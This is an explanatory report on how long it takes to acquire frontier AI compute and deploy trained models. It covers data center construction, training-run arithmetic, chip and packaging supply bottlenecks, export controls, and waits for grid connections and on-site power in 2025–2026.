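# How Quickly Frontier AI Compute Can Be Acquired and Trained Models Deployed

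## What an actor needs, and what counts as frontier scale

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains one on a very large number of specialized chips for weeks or months, then needs chips again, often as many, to answer users' requests. These chips and the time spent running them are called compute. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute whose databases supply many of the public figures on the subject.

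Anyone who suddenly wanted to train or run such a model would have to wait. This wait is called lead time, the time from the decision to obtain something until it is usable. Lead time affects how much warning a government gets of a rival's project and how long an agreement to limit AI would hold after one party chose to break it.

### From chips to a working model

Most of the chips are graphics processors (GPUs) from Nvidia, though Google and Amazon design their own, the TPU and the Trainium. Manufacturers mount the chips in servers, stack the servers in cabinets called racks, and cable the racks together so that the chips can exchange data quickly. Nvidia's standard rack is a little over two meters tall and holds 72 chips, which draw more than 100 kilowatts. That is about ten times the load of a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data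 centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so operators run liquid through metal plates on the chips, and large chillers outside the building release the heat. An empty server hall with a good grid connection may therefore be unsuitable if it lacks liquid cooling.

Electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or both, with diesel generators as backup. In the United States, diesel is a poor way to avoid the wait for a grid connection, because a gigawatt-scale set of generators could reach the pollution threshold for major permits within hours.

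People often confuse IT power with facility power. IT power is the electricity that the computers alone draw, while facility power covers the whole site, including cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) converts IT power to facility power by multiplying by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless there is better evidence for a particular site.

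A site can run only as many chips as its scarcest part allows. For Colossus 2, the Memphis data center of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Epoch AI (2026) projected enough power equipment for about 1.5 gigawatts of computers but permanent cooling for only about 1.39 gigawatts, with mobile coolers to fill the gap. Builders can work on many of these parts at once, so the total wait is shorter than the separate waits added together. The earliest finishing date depends on the critical path, which is the chain of steps that takes the longest when each step must wait for the one before.

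A finished site still needs a model. Training produces the model's weights, a file of numbers, and anyone who has that file can run the model. Running it, called inference, requires serving software that spreads the model across a group of chips, bundles users' requests and returns the answers.

Training and inference need different arrangements of the same hardware. In training, all the chips work on one model and must keep exchanging intermediate results, so developers prefer one tightly connected cluster and occupy it for weeks or months. Inference splits into separate jobs, and a group of chips that holds one copy of the model can serve its users without communicating with other groups. The groups can also be far apart because the network adds little delay. Epoch AI estimates that a signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model takes on the order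 of ten seconds to write a thousand words.

Training in a single cluster is preferable but no longer strictly required. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were both trained across several clusters, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. But each extra link between clusters adds a possible point of failure, and an actor who can only collect chips in scattered lots will find them much easier to use for inference than for training.

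### Four routes to compute, and who can take them

An actor that already has chips can reassign them without buying or building anything, though doing so takes them away from a customer or a product. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Google, for example, has said about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, with the rest split between its laboratory Google DeepMind and internal uses such as recommending content.

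The second route is to rent ready capacity, meaning chips that somebody has already installed, powered and networked. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, normally rent and own very little of the hardware they use. In 2026 Anthropic rented a whole data center from its competitor xAI.

The actor can also buy chips for an existing building, which adds the time needed to get and install them. Building a new site is slowest, because the actor must also secure land, permits and electricity and construct the building.

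The quick routes, reassigning and renting chips, are limited to what the world has already installed, and most of that is in use. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of roughly 20 million Nvidia H100s (the company's main AI chip of 2023 and 2024). Epoch AI estimated that the equivalent of 12 to 16 million were in operation, depending on how long installation takes, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total. A large stock therefore exists outside the frontier laboratories, but an actor would have to outbid or displace its present users to get it.

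An actor's options depend on what it already has. A leading developer has a model, staff and supply contracts, and wants more of each. A large cloud company already has chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70% of the world's AI compute, and all but Meta rent part of theirs to others. A well-funded newcomer has only money, and waits behind existing customers in every queue.

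States can change permit rules or requisition private property, which companies cannot, but they own little of the relevant hardware. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found that the public sector's share of AI supercomputer performance had fallen below 20% by 2025, in a dataset that covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's capacity.

American export controls deny the best chips to the last type of buyer, usually a Chinese company. It can use domestic chips, but the gap in computing capacity is wide. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in early November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The buyer can also smuggle chips. According to an estimate in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, trade records are consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips reaching China illegally through Malaysia.

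### Why published lead times conflict

Even careful estimates of lead time for the same kind of project can differ widely, because people use different start and end points. They may count from the decision, the order, the groundbreaking or the arrival of the first rack, and they may stop counting when the first hall has power or when the whole site is fully operational.

Newly delivered chips take time to get working. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that about three months passed between the delivery of hardware and the first revenue from it; by late 2025 it said this took weeks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) assumes a lag of between half a quarter and two quarters, but counts from when Nvidia books the sale. That can happen before the cloud company has the machines, for instance when Nvidia sells to a server maker. Neither figure includes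 the wait for an order to reach the front of the line, which may be the longest part for a newcomer.

The spread is larger for whole sites. The builder of OpenAI's Stargate Abilene campus in Texas planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts two years after starting construction, while the much smaller Colossus 1 was reportedly built in 122 days. Neither figure includes the months spent choosing land and negotiating for power. Epoch AI also tracks how long American sites take to get from the start of construction to gigawatt scale. It dates each milestone to the earliest point at which it expects the site to have reached it, so these durations will tend to be on the short side.

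The stopping point can matter as much. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses, as going from 42 to 210 megawatts at the end of October 2026. Someone who treated the site as finished when the first 42 megawatts were running would have counted only a fifth of that capacity. A lead time is close to meaningless unless its start, its stopping point and the size of the site are stated.

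### How long a training run takes

Once the chips are running, simple arithmetic gives the length of a training run:

days = FLOP / (chips × speed × utilization × 86,400)

FLOP here is the number of arithmetic operations in the run. Speed is the maximum number of operations one chip can perform per second, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. Utilization is the share of that maximum speed a real workload achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because parts break.

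A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 165 days on 100,000 H100s at 35% utilization. Each H100 can perform 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster has a maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second and achieves 3.5 × 10^19, or about 3.02 × 10^24 operations per day.

The length of the run depends heavily on utilization and number format. The same run takes 231 days at 25% utilization and 129 days at 45%. The speed of 10^15 is for 16-bit arithmetic and agrees with the total that Pilz and colleagues give for Colossus 1 in March 2025, when it had 200,000 chips. An H100 is rated at almost twice that speed in the less precise 8-bit format, which would cut the run to about 84 days if utilization stayed the same.

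The example is close to a real case, xAI's Grok 4. In September 2025 its training run was the largest for which Epoch AI had published an estimate, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimated that it had used the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. A year later Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known run, though it has said that its data on closed frontier models after early 2025 is limited. If the fivefold yearly growth continued, somebody will have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the second half of 2026, but no published measurement confirms this.

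A run of that size would take the 100,000 chips about 827 days. Hardly any developer would accept this, because chips and training methods improve so fast that a developer who started later on better equipment could finish first. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely under current conditions. At the same speed and utilization per chip, finishing in a year would require about 226,000 H100s, and finishing in 100 days would require about 827,000.

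The formula covers only the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into experiments and other research. An actor without a tested recipe would also need the time and chips to do much of that work.

### Frontier scale in late 2026

Frontier scale is the amount of compute that the leading developers use at a stated date. The definition needs a date because the amount grows so quickly. For the same reason, Pilz and colleagues included a system in their dataset only if, when it began operating, it had at least 1% of the performance of the best system then in existence.

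To compare fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing speed. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides a chip's maximum rate of 8-bit operations by that of the H100, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion works best for training, where computing speed is usually the limit. Other uses may be limited by how fast a chip can read its memory, in which case two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents can perform quite differently.

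At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as the largest AI data center in the world, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power and 1.475 million H100-equivalents. It could repeat the 165-day run in about 11 days if every chip worked on it at the same utilization. Power alone is an uncertain guide to what a site can train, because some chips do more computation per watt than others. Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, ranked second by power with 1,037 megawatts but third by compute with 818,000 H100-equivalents. Stargate Abilene had less power (824 megawatts) but more compute (1.019 million H100-equivalents) because its Nvidia chips are newer and more efficient.

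These are outside estimates based on satellite images, permits and company statements. Epoch AI expects its figures for IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that means a range of 890 to 1,740 megawatts.

A developer's whole stock is spread over many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers had in use at the end of 2025, whoever owned the chips:

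| Developer | H100-equivalents, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The estimate for OpenAI is better founded than most because the company has disclosed its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Eleven months later, Colossus 2 alone held about 85% as much compute as OpenAI had been using across all sites at the end of 2025.

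Even the leaders have to wait for sites of this size. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites data center construction time as one reason the largest training runs have stopped growing for now. For a newcomer, the record also keeps rising during construction. According to Epoch AI, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, an actor who took two years to copy today's largest site would open it with less than a tenth of the new record. Construction under way suggests slower growth. The largest site on Epoch AI's list of projects in November 2026, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028, less than double what Colossus 2 has now. Better chips will increase compute beyond what the added power provides, and projects that have yet to break ground may increase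 it too.

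## Supply-chain estimates: how the wait for chips grows with the order

A customer who needs a few hundred chips can usually rent some that are already running. Someone who needs a million may have to wait for a new building, and a much larger order may require a new chip factory. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long it takes to overcome each of these obstacles, and how much a laboratory would be investing in compute when it met them:

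| Main obstacle | Laboratory's investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 0.5 |
| Building an ordinary data center | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Building a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Significantly upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 |
| Building a new cutting-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 |

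### Where the numbers come from

The estimate for renting comes from cloud companies' booking rules. Google Cloud asked for between six hours and three days' notice, and Amazon let customers reserve 512 GPUs for two weeks at first, with extensions later. A thousand H100s can perform roughly 10^24 FLOP in two months. That is the same order of magnitude as the training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, but only about a five-hundredth of Grok 4's. Developers have since rented far more compute (Anthropic, for example, rented a whole xAI data center), so $30 million is no longer a sensible limit for this row.

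For purchases, Epoch AI relied on Meta's experience of taking six months to add 10,000 A100s (the H100's predecessor) to a research cluster, and on analysts' reports that estimated the wait for H100s at tens of weeks.

The estimate for a $3 billion data center has the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI names only one case, Colossus 1, which took 122 days and which it considers exceptional. It calls one to two years "more typical" but gives no examples.

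Meta expected its gigawatt-scale Hyperion site to take four to five years, while the builder of Stargate Abilene, a site of similar scale, planned on two. Epoch AI chose a figure closer to Abilene's because builders put up large sites in phases and can work on several buildings at once. Its text gives one to three years for a gigawatt-scale site, but its table gives two to three. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, and Epoch AI again chose the low end because it thought demand from AI might remove some of the usual delays.

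Upgrading an existing chip factory with the latest machines takes about two years. Most of the machines come from the Dutch company ASML, which took 12 to 18 months to deliver them. Installing them and getting production to run well takes the rest of the time.

A new factory, or fab, has to be built first. American fabs took about two and a half years to construct between 2010 and 2020. Permits can add years. Federal environmental reviews averaged about four and a half years between 2010 and 2018, though Epoch AI expected them to go faster under the present government. Epoch AI estimated four to five years in total.

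Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest chip manufacturer, has since given similar numbers. It makes chips that other companies design, including Nvidia's. In *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full production, or three to five years in total. TSMC is well placed to know, but it also has a reason to stress the difficulty, because Wei was answering a question about would-be competitors.

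### Does each tenfold increase add a year?

Epoch AI concluded from its table that lead time grows by about a year for every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute. A straight line through the midpoints of all six rows, with renting placed at $30 million, has almost exactly that slope, but leaving out the new fab lowers it to about nine months. The rule is therefore rough, especially since each row rests on a handful of cases and Epoch AI repeatedly chose the low end of the range.

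Epoch AI is unsure how quickly the wait grows with the order. It considers it plausible that a tenfold increase adds "4 months instead of 8 months", but the eight-month figure is odd, because Epoch AI gives a year everywhere else. Going from $300 million to $300 billion would add three years at the headline rate of a year per tenfold increase, two years at eight months, and one year at four.

Epoch AI also applies its definition of lead time loosely. It defines lead time as running from the plan for a new model to its deployment, yet none of the rows includes the months of training. For fabs, it starts counting when investors can credibly signal that they will pay, and stops somewhere between the first chips and full production. Epoch AI argues that lead times lengthen with scale under any definition, and this seems right. The exact rate at which they lengthen, which Epoch AI later used to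 forecast a slowdown in the growth of compute, is much less certain.

In practice the wait probably grows in steps. Doubling an order may add no time if the seller has enough stock and the data center has enough power, while a slightly larger order might require a new substation and take an extra year. Some of the waits also overlap, since a laboratory can build its data center while TSMC upgrades a fab.

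The table's biggest weakness is that it depends on how much one laboratory spends, although suppliers have to serve every buyer. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's multi-billion-dollar Graviton deal highlights intensifying CPU shortages in AI infrastructure* cites a projection that the five biggest cloud companies would spend about $750 billion on capital investments in 2026. Not all of this goes to chips, but it is more than twice the spending at which Epoch AI expected a single laboratory to need a new fab. A new buyer with a small order therefore joins a queue that already includes orders large enough to require a new fab.

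Ordinary companies used to wait 30 to 45 days for data center equipment, but by mid-2026 they faced waits of 6, 12 or even 18 months, according to an analyst quoted by Network World (2026). These figures cover servers, storage and network equipment in general, so they do not directly measure the wait for AI chips, but they suggest that six months is now an optimistic estimate for a buyer without special standing.

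The idea that hardware gets disproportionately harder to obtain at large scale predates Epoch AI's table. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the chance that AI would soon be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. They gave the necessary expansion of chip and power production a 46% chance, assuming the earlier steps in their argument had succeeded. They thought manufacturing would be easy if such AI needed about 100,000 silicon wafers, but that the investment would be nearly impossible if it needed a billion, especially with uncertain returns. Epoch AI similarly argues that investors would rather expand tenfold and look at the results than expand a thousandfold at once. However, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were more uncertain about how much hardware AI would need than about how many years it would take to build, while Epoch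 AI's argument depends mostly on the number of years.

### From wafer to rack

An accelerator, a chip specialized for AI, passes through several companies before anyone can use it. TSMC first makes the processor by etching many copies of a circuit into a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. This takes months even without a queue. AI chip makers compete with phone companies for production lines that use the 3-nanometer process, the second newest in commercial use after 2-nanometer.

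Wei told analysts in April 2026 that supply was "very tight", and in July he called the gap between demand and supply "very big" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). An analyst who had assumed that demand for the most advanced chips was 30% to 50% above what TSMC could make asked whether the gap was larger, but Wei would not give a number. According to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*, Wei joked at a groundbreaking ceremony in Arizona that he had no more wafers to share with his customers, and the head of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in accelerators, asked him for more from the stage a few minutes later.

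TSMC is converting some of its older 5-nanometer equipment to 3-nanometer production and building new fabs. In April it expected a new 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, Taiwan, to begin volume production in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona to follow in the second half, and one in Japan in 2028. By October it had moved the Arizona fab up to the third quarter of 2027 and added another fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese account of that month's earnings call.

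Here, too, the length of the wait depends on when the count starts and ends. The Arizona building was complete in April 2026, so at least 14 months will pass between the end of construction and volume production. The additional fab in Tainan should start production 15 to 20 months after TSMC announced it, which looks faster than Wei's two to three years. But TSMC may have begun work before the announcement, and a fab is not yet at full output when volume production starts.

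The finished processor then needs packaging. For AI chips, this means mounting the processor and its memory side by side on an interposer, a silicon base through which they exchange data. TSMC calls its version CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). One package in Nvidia's Blackwell generation holds two very large processor dies and eight stacks of memory. TSMC still does all of its advanced packaging in Asia, so even chips made in Arizona have to be shipped to Taiwan for packaging.

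In July, Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth, and he welcomed competitors who could take on some of the work. Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026) reported that the shortage continued into September. In October, Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that demand remained strong.

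TSMC can't add packaging capacity immediately because the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to Chen (2026) in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*. This figure is TSMC's wait for its machines and doesn't measure how long a customer waits for chips.

The packaging shortage could nevertheless ease in 2027. Chen reports market talk that TSMC's output will reach at least 200,000 CoWoS wafers a month that year. *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that the research arm of the trade publication DIGITIMES expects customers to need an average of 180,000 a month. If both are right, packaging may stop being the main bottleneck before wafers do. However, the 200,000 figure is unconfirmed, and TSMC might not reach it until late in the year.

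The memory in the package is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor very quickly. Public figures on the memory shortage mostly cover price. The consultancy Gartner told Network World that memory prices had risen by 50% to 200%, and it saw no sign that network equipment would get cheaper before the end of 2027. These figures cover memory in general, and price increases don't show how many months a new order would take. HBM also adds to the shortage of wafers, because TSMC makes the bottom layer of some stacks on its 3-nanometer lines.

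Other companies then attach the package to a substrate, the layer that connects it to the circuit board, and test it. Both steps have become bottlenecks. Packages that hold more chips need larger substrates, so each accelerator uses more of the substrate makers' capacity. Wei said in July that testing machines were also scarce.

A server also needs ordinary processors (CPUs) and many small, cheap chips. In spring 2026, buyers waited about six months for a server CPU, up from about two weeks, according to Tom's Hardware. The site attributes the increase to AI agents, which give CPUs more work by running programs and using other software. The chips that regulate a server's power supply and those that monitor its circuit board took 35 to 40 weeks. They come from older production lines, which chipmakers had neglected in favor of more profitable AI products. The research firm TrendForce cut its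 forecast for growth in server shipments in 2026 from 20% to 13% because of the wait for these chips.

A server can't be completed until the slowest of these parts arrives. In spring 2026, a buyer who already had GPUs but hadn't ordered power chips would have waited eight or nine months for the power chips, longer than Epoch AI's estimate for buying GPUs. CoreWeave has reported that getting servers to work takes further weeks or months after they are installed in racks at the site.

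### Nvidia's deals for 2027 and 2028

On October 21, 2026, Nvidia announced agreements with six suppliers to expand several of these steps. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* gives the targets:

| Supplier | Product or service | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ibiden, Unimicron, Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Substrates | 2.5 times as much for Nvidia over three years |
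| SPIL | Optical parts that carry data between chips | 15 times as much by mid-2027 |
| Amkor | Interposer wafers for packaging | more than 4 times as much by the end of 2028 |
| KYEC | Chip testing | twice as much in 2027 as in 2026 |

Hardly any of this will help a buyer before 2027. KYEC, which tests nearly all of Nvidia's chips, expects high-volume production at its expanded Singapore site in February 2027 and at a new American plant in April. Unimicron's additional substrate capacity should start arriving in the second quarter of 2027 and be complete by mid-2028. Work on at least some of these plants must have started well before the announcement, so the few months between October and February don't show how fast anyone could build testing capacity from scratch.

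Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that Nvidia will supply about 12.4 million data center GPUs in 2028, about 50% more than the 8.2 million in 2026. Each GPU will also be more powerful.

### Who gets served first

The average wait is a poor guide to how long a particular buyer will wait, because suppliers don't simply fill orders in the sequence they arrive. Suppose a manufacturer makes 100 racks a month and has orders for 1,200. A buyer whose 300 racks were due in the last three months of the year pays to have them in the first three. Its racks arrive nine months earlier and everyone else's arrive three months later, so the average wait per rack is unchanged.

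By July 2026, Nvidia had promised suppliers $279 billion for components and manufacturing capacity, about seven times TSMC's revenue in the preceding quarter. Its payments help suppliers expand, but new plants take time to build, and until they open, every reservation leaves less capacity for other buyers. Competitors are also securing supply. AMD has announced more than $10 billion of investments in Taiwan, and Google has reportedly reserved capacity at Intel to package over three million of its TPUs in 2028.

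Wei told analysts in April that TSMC does not "play favorites" among its customers, but Chen reported in September that Nvidia and Apple dominated TSMC's advanced capacity and that Amazon's chip unit was getting a larger share of the 3-nanometer lines. Both can be true because TSMC plans its capacity with customers years ahead. Wei estimates that choosing a manufacturing process, preparing the capacity and ramping it up takes about five years. A company that took part in this planning will be far ahead of a newcomer even if TSMC favors neither.

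TSMC also keeps its prices below what some customers would probably pay. Wei said he would not suddenly raise them four- or fivefold, because his customers could not survive it. The 20% increase for packaging that TSMC is reportedly considering, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, is also modest for such a severe shortage. When price does not decide who gets the wafers, a newcomer can't count on getting them by offering more money. Memory makers have raised prices much further, so a rich buyer may have a better chance of getting ahead of other customers there.

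Having a building ready may also help. Wei said TSMC checks the progress of AI data centers, down to the racks, so that its chips do not end up in storage. He was explaining how TSMC plans production, and did not say that it turns away customers whose sites are late. But an actor with money and no data center with power would have trouble showing that it could use the chips soon.

Most buyers of AI chips order from Nvidia or a server maker rather than from TSMC, so their wait depends on how Nvidia divides its own allocation. An unknown company that orders GPUs from Nvidia benefits from Nvidia's place at TSMC but competes with the big cloud companies for Nvidia's supply. If it designed its own chip, it would avoid that competition but start at the back of TSMC's queue. Switching to another manufacturer is not easy either. The newsletter aicentral (2026) reports in *Sold Out* that Samsung has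 limited orders for some of its processes and put existing customers first.

The queue for chips may be shorter than it looks, because buyers who fear a shortage tend to ask for more than they need. Wei said that he believed each customer's forecast, but that "all the truth together is not a truth." If a large developer ran out of money or power, another buyer could take its place in the queue within months. Nobody can plan on that, but it could suddenly make a newcomer's wait much shorter.

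### Chinese buyers and export controls

Chinese companies have to wait for permission as well as for chips. The United States has restricted the sale of the best AI chips to China since October 2022 and has changed the rules several times. In April 2025 it began to require a license for the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. About three months later, Nvidia said that the government would grant the licenses. A Chinese buyer could not have predicted the length of that wait from a supplier's order book.

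The controls also slow China's production of its own chips. They cover HBM and much of the equipment for making advanced chips, and ASML is barred from selling China its most advanced lithography machines. Epoch AI's estimates of two years to upgrade a fab and four to five years to build one assume that ASML will deliver. To match TSMC's best processes, a Chinese manufacturer would first need machines that no Chinese company is known to make in quantity. Even TSMC, which can buy from any supplier it wants, needs five to seven years to develop a new process and bring it to high-volume production. China can get more chips sooner by building fabs for older processes, but those chips are slower and use more electricity for the same work.

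Smuggling avoids the license but has been small by frontier standards. About $3 billion of chips may have reached China through Malaysia, roughly a third of the cost of the hardware for the second phase of Colossus 1.

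## Energy studies: how long electricity takes

Electricity for a data center may take longer to get than the chips it will run. In *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?*, Lovely (2026) defines time to power as the period from a developer's first request for a grid connection until the utility can deliver the agreed number of megawatts. This took 12 to 18 months in 2022, and Lovely now puts it at four years or more. The shell of a data center takes 18 to 24 months to build in most American markets, so a developer who requested a connection and started construction on the same day could wait two years for power after the building was finished.

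### From request to energization

A developer first asks the local utility or grid operator for a certain amount of power at a certain place. Many developers file requests for several sites and build on only one. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cites industry insiders who say two-thirds of data center requests disappear once developers have to pay. In Texas, most large projects had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by July 24, 2026, to enter the grid operator's first group study, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). That comes to $50 million for a gigawatt site.

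Engineers then simulate the grid with the new load attached to find lines and transformers that would overload at peak demand or after another line fails. The result depends on which projects are ahead in the queue, so engineers may have to repeat the study if one withdraws.

If the network has a weak spot, the utility has to reinforce it, perhaps with a new substation or many miles of line. In the United States this can involve several utilities, a regional grid operator, regulators, landowners and local governments. The country built an average of 700 miles of transmission line a year between 2017 and 2021, down from 2,000 a year between 2012 and 2016.

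The utility also needs transformers, which lower the high voltage of long-distance lines to a level that customers can use, and switchgear, which connects circuits and cuts them off when something fails. Manufacturers build large transformers to order. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the wait in North America averages more than two years and can reach five, compared with one year before the COVID-19 pandemic. High-voltage circuit breakers also often have backlogs of several years. Facilities Management Advisor reports that JLL, a real estate company, puts the average global wait for data center equipment at only 33 weeks, but the slowest parts can take much longer. Developers were ordering materials up to 24 months ahead, yet more than half of projects in 2025 had construction delays of three months or more.

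Finally, the utility tests the connection and the grid operator allows the site to draw power. This step, called energization, is usually short, but in Texas it has recently become a bottleneck.

### What the four-year average covers

Lovely cites JLL for an American national average of four years, but JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* contains no national average. The outlook covers the whole world and states that the average wait "in primary data center markets exceeds four years". JLL's *Data center sector enters hyperdrive as Texas prepares to dethrone Virginia* (2025), an announcement about North America, mentions grid connections "averaging four years or longer" but doesn't explain how JLL calculated this.

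Primary markets are the established and most crowded hubs, such as Northern Virginia. JLL also found that 64% of the capacity under construction in North America was outside these markets. The four-year average may therefore overstate the wait for a typical new project, although many developers went elsewhere because the hubs were full.

Other published figures vary widely:

| Area | Wait for a grid connection | Source |
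|---|---|---|
| United States | 1–3 years | International Energy Agency (IEA) and local reporting, cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues |
| Core American markets | 2–4 years | CBRE, another real estate company, cited by Area Development |
| The Americas, new requests for large loads | about 5 years | Market report quoted by WindPress |
| Northern Virginia, 100 megawatts | 7 years on average | Lovely |
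| Germany | up to 7 years | IEA and local reporting |
| Netherlands | up to 10 years | IEA and local reporting |

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up power plants and data centers, which both have to apply for a grid connection. Lovely illustrates the backlog with the 2,060 gigawatts waiting at the end of 2025, but those were power plants and storage projects. American power plants of more than 20 megawatts waited a median of 30 months for approval in 2024 and took another 35 months to begin operating. A shortage of new plants can delay data centers as well, but data centers don't necessarily face the same five-year wait.

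### The Texas pause

Texas had been one of the quicker places to connect. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center seeking a connection through the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT). *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects were requesting over 474 gigawatts. The grid's record demand was 91 gigawatts.

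ERCOT responded the same day by pausing its group study, called Batch Zero. It also stopped approving the energization of data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more, so the pause could delay projects that were nearly finished. On September 21, Abbott also halted state environmental permits for data centers.

The permits resumed by November 16, but National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* found no public sign as of November 28 that ERCOT had lifted the pause on grid approvals, which began nearly four months earlier. The article corrected reports, prompted by the resumed permits, that Texas had ended its freeze. ERCOT's reports on the audit are due by December 10, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them on December 17.

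The queue contained far fewer firm projects than its size suggested. In September, ERCOT provisionally put 66.4 gigawatts of projects in its top tier, marked 127.9 gigawatts for further study, and excluded 302.2 gigawatts from Batch Zero. A serious project may eventually connect sooner because so many others dropped out. But a developer planning a Texas connection in August could not have known about the audit, and averages based on past projects don't include this kind of risk.

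The pause may not apply to sites that generate all their own power, or to about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's grid, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Developers who move to another state risk facing a pause there too. IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections* reports that New York imposed a year-long halt on similar projects in July. In September, the board of Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, voted to pause new applications.

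### Faster ways to get power

The most common way to avoid the grid queue is to burn natural gas on site. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, American developers typically need one to two years to obtain the equipment and save a year or more compared with waiting for the grid.

Gas turbines of about 50 megawatts or more take two to three years or longer to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the largest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) cites quotes of four to seven years, depending on the model. Smaller turbines and reciprocating engines, which use pistons like a car engine, arrive sooner but usually waste more fuel. Developers seem willing to accept that. *How AI is powered* (Better Data Center Project, 2026) estimates that engines and simple turbines make up 80% of the planned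 on-site capacity at Anthropic's contracted sites. It also counts 177 gigawatts of planned gas capacity dedicated to data centers, so the wait for smaller machines could grow too.

A gas plant also needs an air permit. xAI ran turbines at Colossus 1 before it had formal permits, but other developers can't count on doing the same. Even in Texas, a developer with its own turbines could avoid the grid pause but still be delayed by the autumn halt on environmental permits, because the state agency that issues those permits also issues air permits. On-site gas works well for hundreds of megawatts, but at gigawatt scale developers need many spare machines for reliability, and few contractors have experience with plants of this kind.

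Fuel cells, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, pollute less than turbines and can often start sooner, but they remain uncommon because they cost more. Solar panels with batteries could take about two years, but they need a lot of land. A solar developer who works on data centers of more than 100 megawatts told Phillips-Robins and colleagues that permitting was the main obstacle.

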